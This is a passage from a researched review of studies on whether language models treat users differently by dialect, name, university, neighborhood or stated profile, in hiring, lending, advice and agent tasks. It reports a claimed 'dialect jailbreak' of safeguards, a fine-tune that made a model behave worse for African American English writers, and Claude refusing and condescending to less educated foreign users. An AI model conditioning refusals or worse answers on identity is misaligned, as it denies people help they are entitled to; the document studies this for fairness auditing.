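| Instruction | Refusal rate | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 28.9% | 7 |
| States that the user is White | 20.7% | 15 |
| States that the user is Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 |
| African American English | 5.4% | 3 |
| Standard English, no introduction | 4.5% | 5 |
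| Singlish | 0.8% | 2 |

After adjusting for topic and each sentence's difficulty, Haq and Saldías estimate that stating "Black" instead of "White" raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points. They call the low refusal rates for dialect a "dialect jailbreak" and argue that safeguards are triggered by identity words but miss the same identity when it is signaled by dialect.

The control undermines this interpretation. Gemma refused slightly more requests in African American English than in plain standard English, so the dialect didn't bypass refusals that standard English triggered. In the low-refusal versions, the user didn't introduce himself. The same problem affects the study's estimate that the "implicit" condition multiplied the odds of refusal by 0.0155. For white users, the reference group in that estimate, the implicit version was the plain instruction in standard English,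 so the figure measures the effect of leaving out the introduction, not of dialect.

Most of the refusals also weren't clearly safety responses. Only 38 of the 1,743 were outright refusals. In nearly all the others, Gemma did something other than complete the sentence, such as asking for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías count these replies as refusals because the user doesn't get an answer, and they point out that a real need for clarification should not depend on the user's race. That is a good argument that the extra burden is unfair, but it doesn't show that a safeguard caused it. The introduction might instead have made Gemma treat the request as the start of a conversation. For example, one of its answers to the self-described Black sales executive ended by wishing him luck with his sales work.

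The dialect instructions were also more casual, so tone could have affected refusals too. "Yo", "wif" and "lil'" are slang or phonetic spellings as much as they are dialect. The researchers drafted the wording with help from a language model and checked it against linguistic descriptions instead of asking native speakers to write it. Refusals in African American English didn't fall below the control, so there is no drop for tone to explain, although tone and dialect could have had opposite effects that canceled out. The lower refusal rate for Singlish could come from the dialect, the tone or the different phrasing of the instruction.

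Telling these explanations apart would require at least three more versions: a casual instruction in standard English, an introduction that mentions only the job, and a statement of race written in dialect. Without the last version, the study can't show whether dialect weakens the reaction to a stated identity.

Comparing stated identities isolates the effect of identity much better, because the instructions differ by a single word. Replacing "White" with "Black" raised Gemma's refusal rate from 20.7% to 28.9%, so the identity word does affect refusals. But adding an introduction for a white user raised the rate by 16 percentage points, about twice as much.

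The remaining effects are small. Haq and Saldías used a classifier to estimate the probability that each response portrayed its subject negatively, then subtracted the same estimate for the original Wikipedia text. Compared with the plain instruction, African American English raised this difference by 0.6 percentage points and Singlish by 1.6. The responses' similarity to the Wikipedia text averaged nearly 0.9 and differed between groups by less than 0.01.

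### Tests that point the other way

A small experiment on another model found no effect of dialect. *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with pairs of requests in standard and African American English. In one pair, the user urgently needs money and asks how to make "a quick buck" without much effort. The model answered each request ten times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment (roughly, how well they avoided harmful or hostile content). The scores were nearly identical for the two dialects.

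This counts against the idea that dialect generally switches off safety training, but the test used few prompts and may have been too easy. A well-tuned model rarely gives a harmful answer to an ordinary question, so its answers would score near the top in both dialects even if users of one dialect got less useful advice. The scores also don't measure stereotypes or answer quality, where earlier studies had found gaps. *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* also fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 examples that taught it to behave much worse when the user wrote in African American English, so training can make bad behavior depend on dialect.

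Dialect can also trigger safeguards instead of avoiding them. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters that screen requests to image generators, using 23,080 paired prompts in five English dialects. One filter wrongly flagged harmless prompts more often when they were in dialect, because it reacted to surface features of the language rather than the user's intent. These filters are separate classifiers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot's own refusals. But it is evidence against a general rule that safeguards respond only to stated identities.

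### Accents in spoken requests

Some newer models accept speech directly, and a voice can reveal where a person comes from even when the words don't. If many speakers read the same text aloud, differences in a model's answers can't come from vocabulary, grammar or spelling, which were the main source of doubt in the written tests.

*VIBE* (2026) used real recordings to test speech-based models on open-ended tasks. Its main accent test used recordings of speakers all reading the same paragraph. A second test used 24 speakers with various first languages, who read a wider range of sentences. Models that showed more accent bias in one test tended to show more in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Most of the larger differences remained statistically significant despite the small number of speakers.

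In the second collection, accent bias was highest when the models gave advice, with an average score of 8.25, and lowest when they reviewed job candidates, at 1.97. This fits the suspicion that models are more careful in tasks that look like hiring decisions than in ordinary requests for help. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and advice may leave more room for answers to vary than a candidate review does.

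Speech has its own confounds, because recordings of two people reading the same paragraph also differ in the speakers' age, pitch and speed and in sound quality. Lambert's technique avoided most of these differences by recording the same speaker twice. The accents here mainly signal a first language or a country of origin, so the results are only weak evidence of how a model would react to a Black American's accent.

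### Inferred race, register or poor comprehension

A model could react to dialect for at least three reasons. It might infer that the writer is Black, it might treat the text as informal or uneducated regardless of who wrote it, or it might misunderstand the text. Hofmann and colleagues tested the last two explanations on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

The first comparison used the same stories in different varieties of English. African American English produced a stereotype strength of 0.029, compared with 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, which was not significantly different from zero. The models therefore reacted more strongly to some nonstandard varieties than to others. Appalachian English shares features such as "ain't" with African American English, which may explain its intermediate score.

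They then looked at single features. The habitual "be", as in "she be drinking" for "she's usually drinking", had the largest effect, at 0.111. Features common in casual English everywhere had about half that effect, with 0.054 for "ain't" and 0.049 for dropping the "g" in words like "walking". "Finna", meaning "about to", scored 0.070, while the related Southern phrase "fixin to" scored 0.033. The most distinctively Black features had the largest effects, which suggests that informality is not the whole explanation.

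The level of formality probably still contributes to the main results. The translations of the tweets change slang as well as grammar, for example replacing "trippin" with "overreacting". In at least one pair, the dialect version contains a racial term that the translation replaces with "guy", so race was not completely absent from the wording. Inserting random errors into the standard texts also produced a stereotype strength of 0.048, about half the 0.097 for real dialect. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to errors that happen to resemble the dialect, such as missing verbs. The invented error "he am going", which doesn't occur in the dialect, had no such effect.

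The results for GPT-3.5 make it unlikely that the model simply infers from dialect that a speaker is Black and then responds as it would if the speaker's race were stated. If it did, its associations with dialect should have become as positive as those with stated race. Either the dialect carries negative associations of its own, or the inference about race is too weak or too different from an explicit statement to trigger the trained response. The study by Tonneau and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 rarely guessed "Black" from dialect, is compatible with both explanations.

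Abdullah and Orji designed their study to separate identity from social prestige. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin signal the same nationality and race, but many people dismiss Pidgin as "broken English". If a model rates Pidgin speakers lower than speakers of Nigerian Standard English, race can't explain the difference. If it rates speakers of Nigerian Standard English lower than speakers of standard American English, low prestige is a less likely explanation, although nationality could matter as well as race.

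Poor comprehension of the dialect does not explain the stereotypes well. The models were much worse at predicting the texts with random errors than the dialect texts, yet they associated the errors with fewer stereotypes. Larger models were also better at predicting African American English but no less prejudiced.

Comprehension of dialect matters more when the model answers a user's question than when it judges a stranger. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they systematically preferred standard English. They describe language models as routinely misinterpreting African American English and "correcting" it. A model that misreads how long a user has had a symptom could give worse advice without forming any view of who the user is. Researchers could check for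 this by having the model restate each question in standard English and comparing its answers only where the restatement was right.

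## Names, schools and neighborhoods in hiring, lending and advice

Names are easier to test than dialect, because a researcher can change a name without changing anything else in the text. Social scientists were using this approach in correspondence audits long before language models existed. In these audits, they send employers, landlords or lenders matched applications that differ only in a cue to identity, such as the applicant's name, and compare the replies.

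### From job applications to language models

The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). They answered about 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. Employers responded to 9.65% of résumés with distinctively white names and 6.45% of those with distinctively Black names, so the callback rate was about 50% higher for white names.

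Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger audit for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

Random assignment shows that the name caused the gap, but not whether the reaction was to the race or the social class it suggests. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked people which race they associated with various names. They were more likely to identify names like DaShawn and Tanisha, which are common among the children of less educated Black mothers, as Black than names like Jalen and Nia, which are common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. The names that signal race most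 clearly therefore also tend to signal a lower social class. An employer who rejects Tanisha may be reacting to either, as may a language model that gives Tyrone different advice.

A researcher auditing a language model can easily submit the same case thousands of times, changing only the name. But a result from 20 names may not hold for other names, even if it is based on ten thousand answers. Models can also change their answers after trivial edits, so a difference between one Black name and one white name is evidence about race only if it recurs across many names and is larger than the differences among white names.

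In *What's in a Name?*, an early audit of this kind, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, for example in negotiating over a car or predicting an election. Across 42 prompt templates, names associated with women and racial minorities led to worse outcomes, and names associated with Black women led to the worst. Adding a relevant number to the prompt could counteract the gap, but other details had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened it. The audit tested third-person fairness, since the named person was not the user. The name has no bearing on what a car is worth, although a candidate's race or gender might affect an election.

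Most of the audits that followed also tested only finished models, so they can't show what training changed. The main exception comes from OpenAI.

### Names in ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, report that ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of chats at the time. They took 1.1 million opening messages from real chats and had OpenAI's models answer each one as if it came from users with different names. The messages covered 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or creating a résumé. The user's name is irrelevant to most of these requests.

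Another model, GPT-4o, compared the answers and found no significant differences in quality between genders or racial groups. To look for stereotypes, the researchers showed it two answers to the same message, one written for each group, and asked whether giving them to those groups would reinforce a harmful stereotype. They didn't tell it which answer was written for which group. In earlier trials where they did, GPT-4o labeled almost any difference as harmful, often even after the researchers swapped the groups.

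Some pairs match a stereotype by chance. Asked for projects in "ECE", for example, ChatGPT may suggest early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose it chooses education for 60% of users with female names and 40% of those with male names. In a random pair, the woman gets education and the man engineering 36% of the time, and the reverse happens 16% of the time. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first. With $p_F$ and $p_M$ as the rates at which the two groups get the education answer, the result is

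$$p_F(1-p_M) - (1-p_F)\,p_M = p_F - p_M,$$

or 20 percentage points in the example. If the name had no effect, the two rates would cancel out.

In all the newer models, the net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in random chats and below 1% in every task. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer, but those results are less reliable because GPT-4o's ratings matched people's ratings less closely. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names.

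Eloundou and colleagues also tested models before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model on feedback. Across four models and several tasks, the final versions showed roughly 3 to 12 times less bias. This is some of the best evidence that post-training can reduce the effect of an implicit cue, and it comes from answers to users, which most audits don't examine.

The gap between names shrank after reinforcement learning, but this does not show that the models stopped responding to names. It may have shrunk only because nearly everyone now gets the same answer, as in the reward calculation for the weight-loss question. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered the question "What is 44:4" by telling Melissa about adults and infants and Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Learning the right answer had also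 removed the stereotype from its responses. The finished models' stereotype rates were highest in open-ended tasks like writing stories, where many answers are equally good and one would expect any remaining influence of the name to show.

The earlier versions may also have gone through supervised fine-tuning already, in which case they were not true base models.

Stereotypes were about twice as common when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the custom instructions, a profile users can write themselves. We can't tell from either result exactly what happens when a user signs a message as Tyrone.

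### Which names the models favor

Human employers in the classic audits favored white names, but many tuned models do the opposite. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) inserted different first names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the person described. All 19 rated people with Black names more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The advantage for Arab names was 7.6 points.

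However, 18 of the same 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points, and 18 rated them as more aggressive, by 1.2 points. The models also tended to rate people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident and less sociable. The hiring results alone would have suggested that these models favor minorities.

Törnberg suggests that instruction tuning overcorrected for discrimination in hiring, which is easy to audit and gets a lot of public attention, but left other stereotypes in place. The study included no base models, so it can't confirm this. Overcorrection still seems a plausible explanation for the hiring result, since it fits the hiring results of Wang and colleagues, who did test base models. Karvonen and Marks (2025) also found that tuned models favored Black and female candidates when hiring prompts included realistic details.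 There is less evidence that the character ratings carried over from the base models, since tuning could have changed those too.

The effects on character are also small. Törnberg tested 2,964 combinations of model, trait and ethnic group, and only 116 showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. For Black names and aggression, the difference was significant in just one model. The agreement among models is more convincing, but the 19 models are not independent, because they were trained on similar text and eight of them come from OpenAI. The choice of names may exaggerate the effect too. Törnberg used software to select the most distinctive names for each group, and Gaddis's results suggest that the most distinctive Black names may also signal class.

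In the same study, dialect had a much larger effect on hireability, in the opposite direction. When Törnberg rewrote short introductions in African American English, the models rated the writers 30.5 points less hireable than when the introductions were in standard English. This fits the idea that training corrected the models' response to the cue that auditors check most often. The models could also have been reacting to informality, which an employer might consider relevant to some jobs, whereas a first name reveals nothing about a candidate's ability.

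Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, report preferences for white, female, older and more popular names. They gave small tuned models a sentence with a blank, such as one about the next director of ten teams, and asked which of two names fit best. Their evidence on race is weak, because the estimated effect favored white names in three models and slightly disfavored them in the other two. The order of the names had a much larger effect, with odds of between 2.5 and 22 to 1 in favor of the first name. Some sentences also make one name a better guess, such as a name popular in the 1980s for someone who has just celebrated a 45th birthday. The task involves neither a user nor a decision about a candidate, so it measures associations rather than unequal treatment.

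### A borrower's university

A university is a more ambiguous cue than a name because it can indicate education and income as well as race. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, had five tuned models act as loan officers and set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. One version of the prompt stated whether the applicant was Black or white. Another gave the applicant's university, either Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students are Black.

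The table shows the average extra interest for Black applicants or Howard graduates, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The short prompt contained only a credit score and the identity cue. The full prompt added details such as income, debt and loan size.

| Model | Short prompt, race stated | Short prompt, university | Full prompt, race stated | Full prompt, university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
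| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 42 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 1 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 27 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | −13 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 24 | 16 | 12 |

With the full prompt, every model charged Howard graduates higher rates on average than BYU graduates, though most applicants got the same rate with either university. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the rate differed for only 28 of the 197 applicants, but for those 28 it averaged more than a percentage point lower with BYU.

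In the full prompt, stated race raised the interest rate by an average of 18 basis points across the five models, twice as much as the university did. If training had suppressed the reaction to stated race but not the reaction to proxies, the university should have produced the larger gap. However, Cook and Kazinnik restricted the models to numerical answers so that they could not refuse. In an ordinary chat, a tuned model might have declined to set an interest rate on the basis of race or objected to the question.

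The direction of the gap also depended on the task and the role. When Mistral had only a credit score and the applicant's race, it charged Black applicants with low scores more but was also more confident about approving their loans. It charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white ones when playing a white loan officer, and 37 basis points less when playing a Black one. When the cue was a university, it charged Howard graduates more in both roles.

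The applicants were third parties, and the full prompt already included most of the financial information that a university could help predict, so naming the university should have added little. But Howard and BYU differ in more than their students' race. BYU is a Mormon university in Utah, while Howard is in Washington, DC, and a model might associate their graduates with different habits, local economies or levels of wealth. Comparing only these two universities can't separate the effects of those associations from the effect of race.

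Cook and Kazinnik therefore examined the models' internal activations. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a loan applicant was Black or white, and subtracted the activations for one version from those for the other. At each layer, they used principal component analysis to find the main pattern in these differences, which gave them a direction for race. To see whether mentioning a university activated this direction, they measured how closely the activations for each word in a sentence aligned with it.

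The alignment peaked at the university's name. Cook and Kazinnik conclude that the university activates the same layers as stated race and that the model treats it as an indicator of race. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of heatmaps for one pair of universities. Every word passes through every layer, so the relevant test is whether the activations move in the same direction within a layer. The sentences about Howard and BYU are identical up to the university's name, so any difference between them has to start there. Comparing two mostly white universities, or several historically Black ones, would show whether the peak is related to race.

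They also tried to reduce the gap by adding the race direction to the activations for one group of applicants. They tested strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept whichever produced the smallest gap. With the full prompt and a university as the cue, the average absolute gap fell from 16.2 to 7 basis points in Llama 3.1 70B and from 22.1 to 17.4 in Command R. It stayed at 1.3 in Mistral.

Cook and Kazinnik were almost guaranteed to find some reduction, because their options included a strength of zero and they chose the best one using the same 197 applications on which they reported the result. They also altered only one group's applications, so any direction that raised or lowered interest rates in general could have narrowed the gap, whether or not it represented race. A comparison with random directions and a test on new applications would address both problems. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding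 that probes trained on stated race also separate surnames remains better evidence that explicit and implicit cues share a representation.

### Neighborhoods in mortgage applications

Where a person lives can reveal their race in much the same way, especially in segregated American cities. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested this with real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. They gave four tuned models two versions of each application. One described the applicant's actual neighborhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other described a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. The applicant's finances were identical within each of the 8,373 pairs.

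The prompt never gave the applicant's race, but it stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighborhood. This cue is more explicit than an address, because the model didn't have to know anything about the place. The racial makeup of an area is not a legitimate reason to deny a loan. A neighborhood can be relevant to a mortgage because it affects what the house is worth, but the prompt already gave the size of the loan relative to the house's value.

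Three of the four models denied significantly more applications from minority neighborhoods. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods, compared with 34% when the same applicants appeared to live in white neighborhoods. Mistral 7B treated the two versions of each application almost equally.

Models could still treat applicants differently when denial rates were equal. The models had to choose from nine standard reasons for each denial, and Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons in pairs where the model had denied both versions. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the matched white neighborhoods. It chose "Other", which doesn't tell applicants what to fix or dispute, in 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the white ones.

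Some of the other reasons had no basis in the application. Llama Open Finance 8B, a version of Llama adapted for financial work, cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods in several states, although the prompt did not include it. Llama 3.1 8B cited collateral more often for minority neighborhoods, although the loan was equally large relative to the house's value in both versions of the application. These reasons also matched the original lenders' reasons slightly less well for minority neighborhoods than for white ones. The models were apparently not just repeating what the lenders had seen in these applicants.

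Agarwal and colleagues then added instructions against bias. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the minority version, averaged over states and racial groups.

| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore neighborhood demographics | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
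| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | Near 0 | 1.8 |

The instruction to ignore demographics halved the gap in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model then began to cite credit history more often for minority neighborhoods, which it had not done before. A more general instruction to be fair and follow the law increased Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. Qwen also now gave fewer reasons for Black neighborhoods in Illinois than for white ones, but it chose "Other" in 68.1% of denials for Black neighborhoods, compared with 41.7% for white ones. An auditor who only counted reasons would have concluded that the instruction helped applicants from Black neighborhoods.

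These results may not apply to the systems that lenders would use. All four models are small. The researchers also didn't use the chat formats the models were trained on, which could have weakened the effect of the added instructions in particular. The applications didn't include credit scores or savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighborhood than they would have with a complete file. The study included no base models.

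### Districts in Indian financial advice

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) tested how GPT-4o advises users themselves, rather than how it treats third parties like the mortgage applicants. The dataset contains 31,734 GPT-4o responses to invented people in India who all make the same request for financial advice. Their profiles state a gender and may add details such as age, education, employment, caste or one of 777 districts. GPT-4o also estimated each person's current wealth, income and savings, and what these would be after following its advice.

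When profiles didn't mention a district, GPT-4o assumed that men started with 60.1% more total resources (wealth, income and savings combined) than women. When profiles included the district, the difference fell to 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more heavily on gender when it isn't told where someone lives.

But the profiles in the two experiments also differed in age. Those in the district experiment were all 25, while those without a district went up to age 70. GPT-4o assigned an average wealth of about 14,000 rupees to the 25-year-olds without a district and 699,000 to the 70-year-olds, so the oldest profiles disproportionately affected the average gap. Comparing profiles of the same age gives a very different result.

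| Profiles | Ages | Men's lead in average resources before advice | Men's lead in average resources after advice | Men's lead in median resources after advice, age 25 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without district | 18 to 70 | 60.1% | 46.8% | 6.7% |
| With district | 25 | 2.5% | 7.9% | 15.4% |

At age 25, the median gap after advice was larger with the district than without it, although the gap without it was not statistically significant. Before the advice, the median gap at this age was zero in both experiments. The difference in age could therefore explain most or all of the apparent benefit of adding a district. Testing the district's effect properly would require adding districts to the same profiles without changing their ages.

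GPT-4o did use the district, giving higher estimates for people in richer places. At the state level, the estimates had a correlation of more than 0.8 with economic output per person. Much of this is legitimate, since local wages and prices affect a financial plan. A district could also act as a proxy for caste or religion, but Mahajan didn't compare the districts' populations by either, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o uses place to infer a protected attribute.

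Gender still affected the advice when the district was known. GPT-4o mentioned risky assets such as stocks to 42.9% of men and 33.5% of women, and family or dependents to 1.9% of men and 8.9% of women. These word counts are more informative than the study's main measure of biased wording, which used a language model to judge pairs of answers to men and women. In the profiles without districts or castes, the model found bias in at least 94% of pairs in every subgroup. People who reviewed 200 cases agreed with 97% of its judgments, but Eloundou and colleagues' experience suggests caution about automated judges that find bias in almost every difference.

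Post-training also had not stopped GPT-4o from responding to an openly stated caste. It predicted that people from the Scheduled Castes, once regarded as "untouchable", would have 114,000 rupees less in total resources after advice than people in the General category, which covers castes outside India's official lists of disadvantaged groups. It mentioned government schemes to 70.7% of people from the Scheduled Castes and 34% of people in the General category. Some of those recommendations may be useful, because certain programs are reserved for disadvantaged castes. The lower financial estimates are harder to justify for people with the same education and employment, although they may reflect real inequality in India.

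Newer models also respond to stated identities. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, about salaries, raises, job offers and freelance prices. In most prompts, the user stated one characteristic, such as a caste, a religion or a rural background, while the qualifications or services stayed the same. The recommended amounts differed by 20.2% on average between matched prompts. For most models, the largest gaps were between urban and rural identities. Location may be relevant to what a freelancer can charge, but it is less relevant to the starting salary of a graduate recruited on campus.

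The 20.2% figure averages the size of each difference and ignores its direction, so it doesn't mean that the models consistently recommended a fifth less for one group than another. If a model recommended 1 million rupees for one group and 1.2 million for another, then reversed the amounts in the next scenario, the average difference would be 18% even though the totals for the two groups were equal. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, the highest score was 0.27, for Claude Opus 4.7. The rankings were more consistent than chance, but the favored group still varied a good deal between scenarios.

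## Stated profiles and recognized users

In the Indian salary study, users mentioned their caste or religion in the same message as their question. A chatbot with memory can have such details before the conversation starts, and an AI agent that handles someone's email can look them up. Researchers test whether this information affects the response by placing it before a request and leaving the request unchanged.

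### How a persona experiment works

In the simplest version of the test, researchers put a short biography of the user before a question. They ask the model the same question with several different biographies and once without one, then compare the results. If the question comes from a school science exam, the right answer is the same for everyone, so any consistent difference in accuracy comes from the biography.

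A biography may still affect responses for reasons other than who the person is, because it also makes the prompt longer, adds new topics and has its own style. As with the self-introductions in the study by Haq and Saldías, it is cleaner to compare two biographies that differ in one detail.

"Persona" also has another meaning in role-play experiments, where the prompt tells the model to answer as a member of some group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares ways of doing this, such as stating the group outright or implying it with a person's name, and one of its measures is how often the model replies in a language other than English. A model told to play a Hispanic person may reply in Spanish as a crude way of following the instruction, but a user who mentions being Hispanic hasn't asked for that. Role-play experiments measure how a model portrays a group, so they are poor evidence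 of how it treats users who belong to that group.

### Less educated and foreign users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. The results therefore describe 2024 models, although the conference version appeared in March 2026. The user biographies described, among others, a Harvard neuroscientist, an Indian astrophysicist who writes imperfect English, a Texan with little schooling, and Alexei, a Russian villager with little schooling and little English.

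On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than they were without a biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than usual. When Alexei asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat, Claude declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Without the biography, it correctly answered nuclear bombs. When the researchers read through refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

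These biographies differ in writing style as well as in the facts they state. Alexei's is in broken English, so the models could have been reacting to his nationality, his schooling or his grammar. A smaller experiment separates these factors better. It used two pairs of biographies, one for an American and one for an Iranian. Within each pair, the wording was very similar, the hobbies were identical, and education was the only fact that differed. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

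| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude was 25.5 points less accurate for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one, but the gap between the two Americans was only 2.4 points. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Llama was less accurate with any biography than with none, but it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so its drop can't be a simple penalty for lack of education. With the wording controlled, the evidence for such a penalty comes mainly from Claude.

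Some of Claude's replies suggest that it was confused about its role. One began with a stage direction about speaking in broken English and continued, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Claude was apparently playing Alexei instead of answering him. The prompt was a biography followed by a question, and nothing in it indicated that the biography described the user. Misunderstanding the prompt is a different failure from withholding information from people the model considers uneducated, although the user gets a useless answer in both cases.

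Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback contributes to the problem. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm their misconceptions, which could teach a model to give such answers to people who seem uneducated. The study included no base models, so this remains a hypothesis.

Later studies support parts of the result but don't repeat the test. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 variants of real writing requests at different levels of English fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. Response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests but didn't copy spelling mistakes. This supports the fluency finding in newer models, but the study varied how the requests were written rather than giving the models a profile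 of the user.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests current chatbots in whole conversations with simulated users. On the same 132 customer-service tasks, OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with users who doubted themselves and 72% with users who asked for reasons. However, the two kinds of user also wrote different messages, so some conversations may have been harder.

### Advice about eating disorders

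In *Safer for Whom?* (November 2026), Wang, Chu and colleagues applied the biography method to eating disorders, a subject where a bad answer can do serious harm. They took 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum. A typical question, paraphrased, is how to lose 20 pounds in a month. Three open-weight models, GLM-5.2, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, answered each question without a biography and with 16 different ones. Each biography stated two of three characteristics: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (female or male), and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, as low or high. About 70% of the biographies also indicated that the user had an eating disorder or was vulnerable to one.

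Another model, Claude, graded each answer on seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered behavior or helping to hide symptoms. An answer received 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high in each category. The safety score is the share of the maximum of 14 points:

$$S = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{k=1}^{7}s_k.$$

Moving one category from medium to low risk therefore raises the score by about 7 percentage points.

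All three models gave safer answers to women than to men, and to White users than to Black or Asian users. These gaps were statistically significant but mostly below 5 points, which is less than a one-step change in one category per answer. BMI had a much larger effect. Answers to low-BMI users scored about 15 points higher in Gemma and GLM and 25 points higher in Qwen. Stating that the user had an eating disorder raised scores by 10 to 14 points.

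This pattern matches the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, White women. Part of the BMI gap may be sensible, since losing weight is more dangerous for someone who is already underweight. But people with a high BMI can have eating disorders too, and these questions came from a community where that risk was obvious. The gaps by race and gender are smaller but harder to justify.

Claude read the biography along with the answer when grading, so the stated race or BMI could have affected the grade itself. If Claude treated low-BMI users as more vulnerable, it would probably have graded the same advice to them more harshly, which would have hidden part of the BMI gap. The effect on the race and gender gaps is harder to predict. One clinician checked a sample of the grades and mostly agreed with them, but the sample included only answers written without a biography. A better check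 would be to have Claude grade identical answers with the biographies swapped.

The models refused only 0.04% of requests, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed these differences. The race and gender cues were also explicit, yet small gaps remained in the finished models. This is evidence that safety fine-tuning doesn't always suppress conditioning on stated attributes, but without base-model results, we can't tell whether the gaps were larger before fine-tuning.

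In other work, refusals do vary with the user. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of the user can predict whether it will refuse a given prompt.

### What shopping agents do with a user's finances

An agent that books flights may have access to its user's profile and inbox. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether 13 models recommend different products to rich and poor users. In about 325,000 trials, the agents chose flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programs for 32 invented people, all named Alex.

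For flights, each agent searched the same 200 tickets between Denver and Chicago and recommended five. The user asked for a flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight, or a flight under $200. The user mentioned nothing else about money, but the agent could look up their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighborhood.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with enough valid results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, and the flights it recommended to wealthy users cost an average of $198 more. That figure, which news reports repeated in October 2026, is an average across all four requests. When users asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was $20 for Claude and $208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. A price limit in dollars nearly eliminated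 the gap in most of the more capable models.

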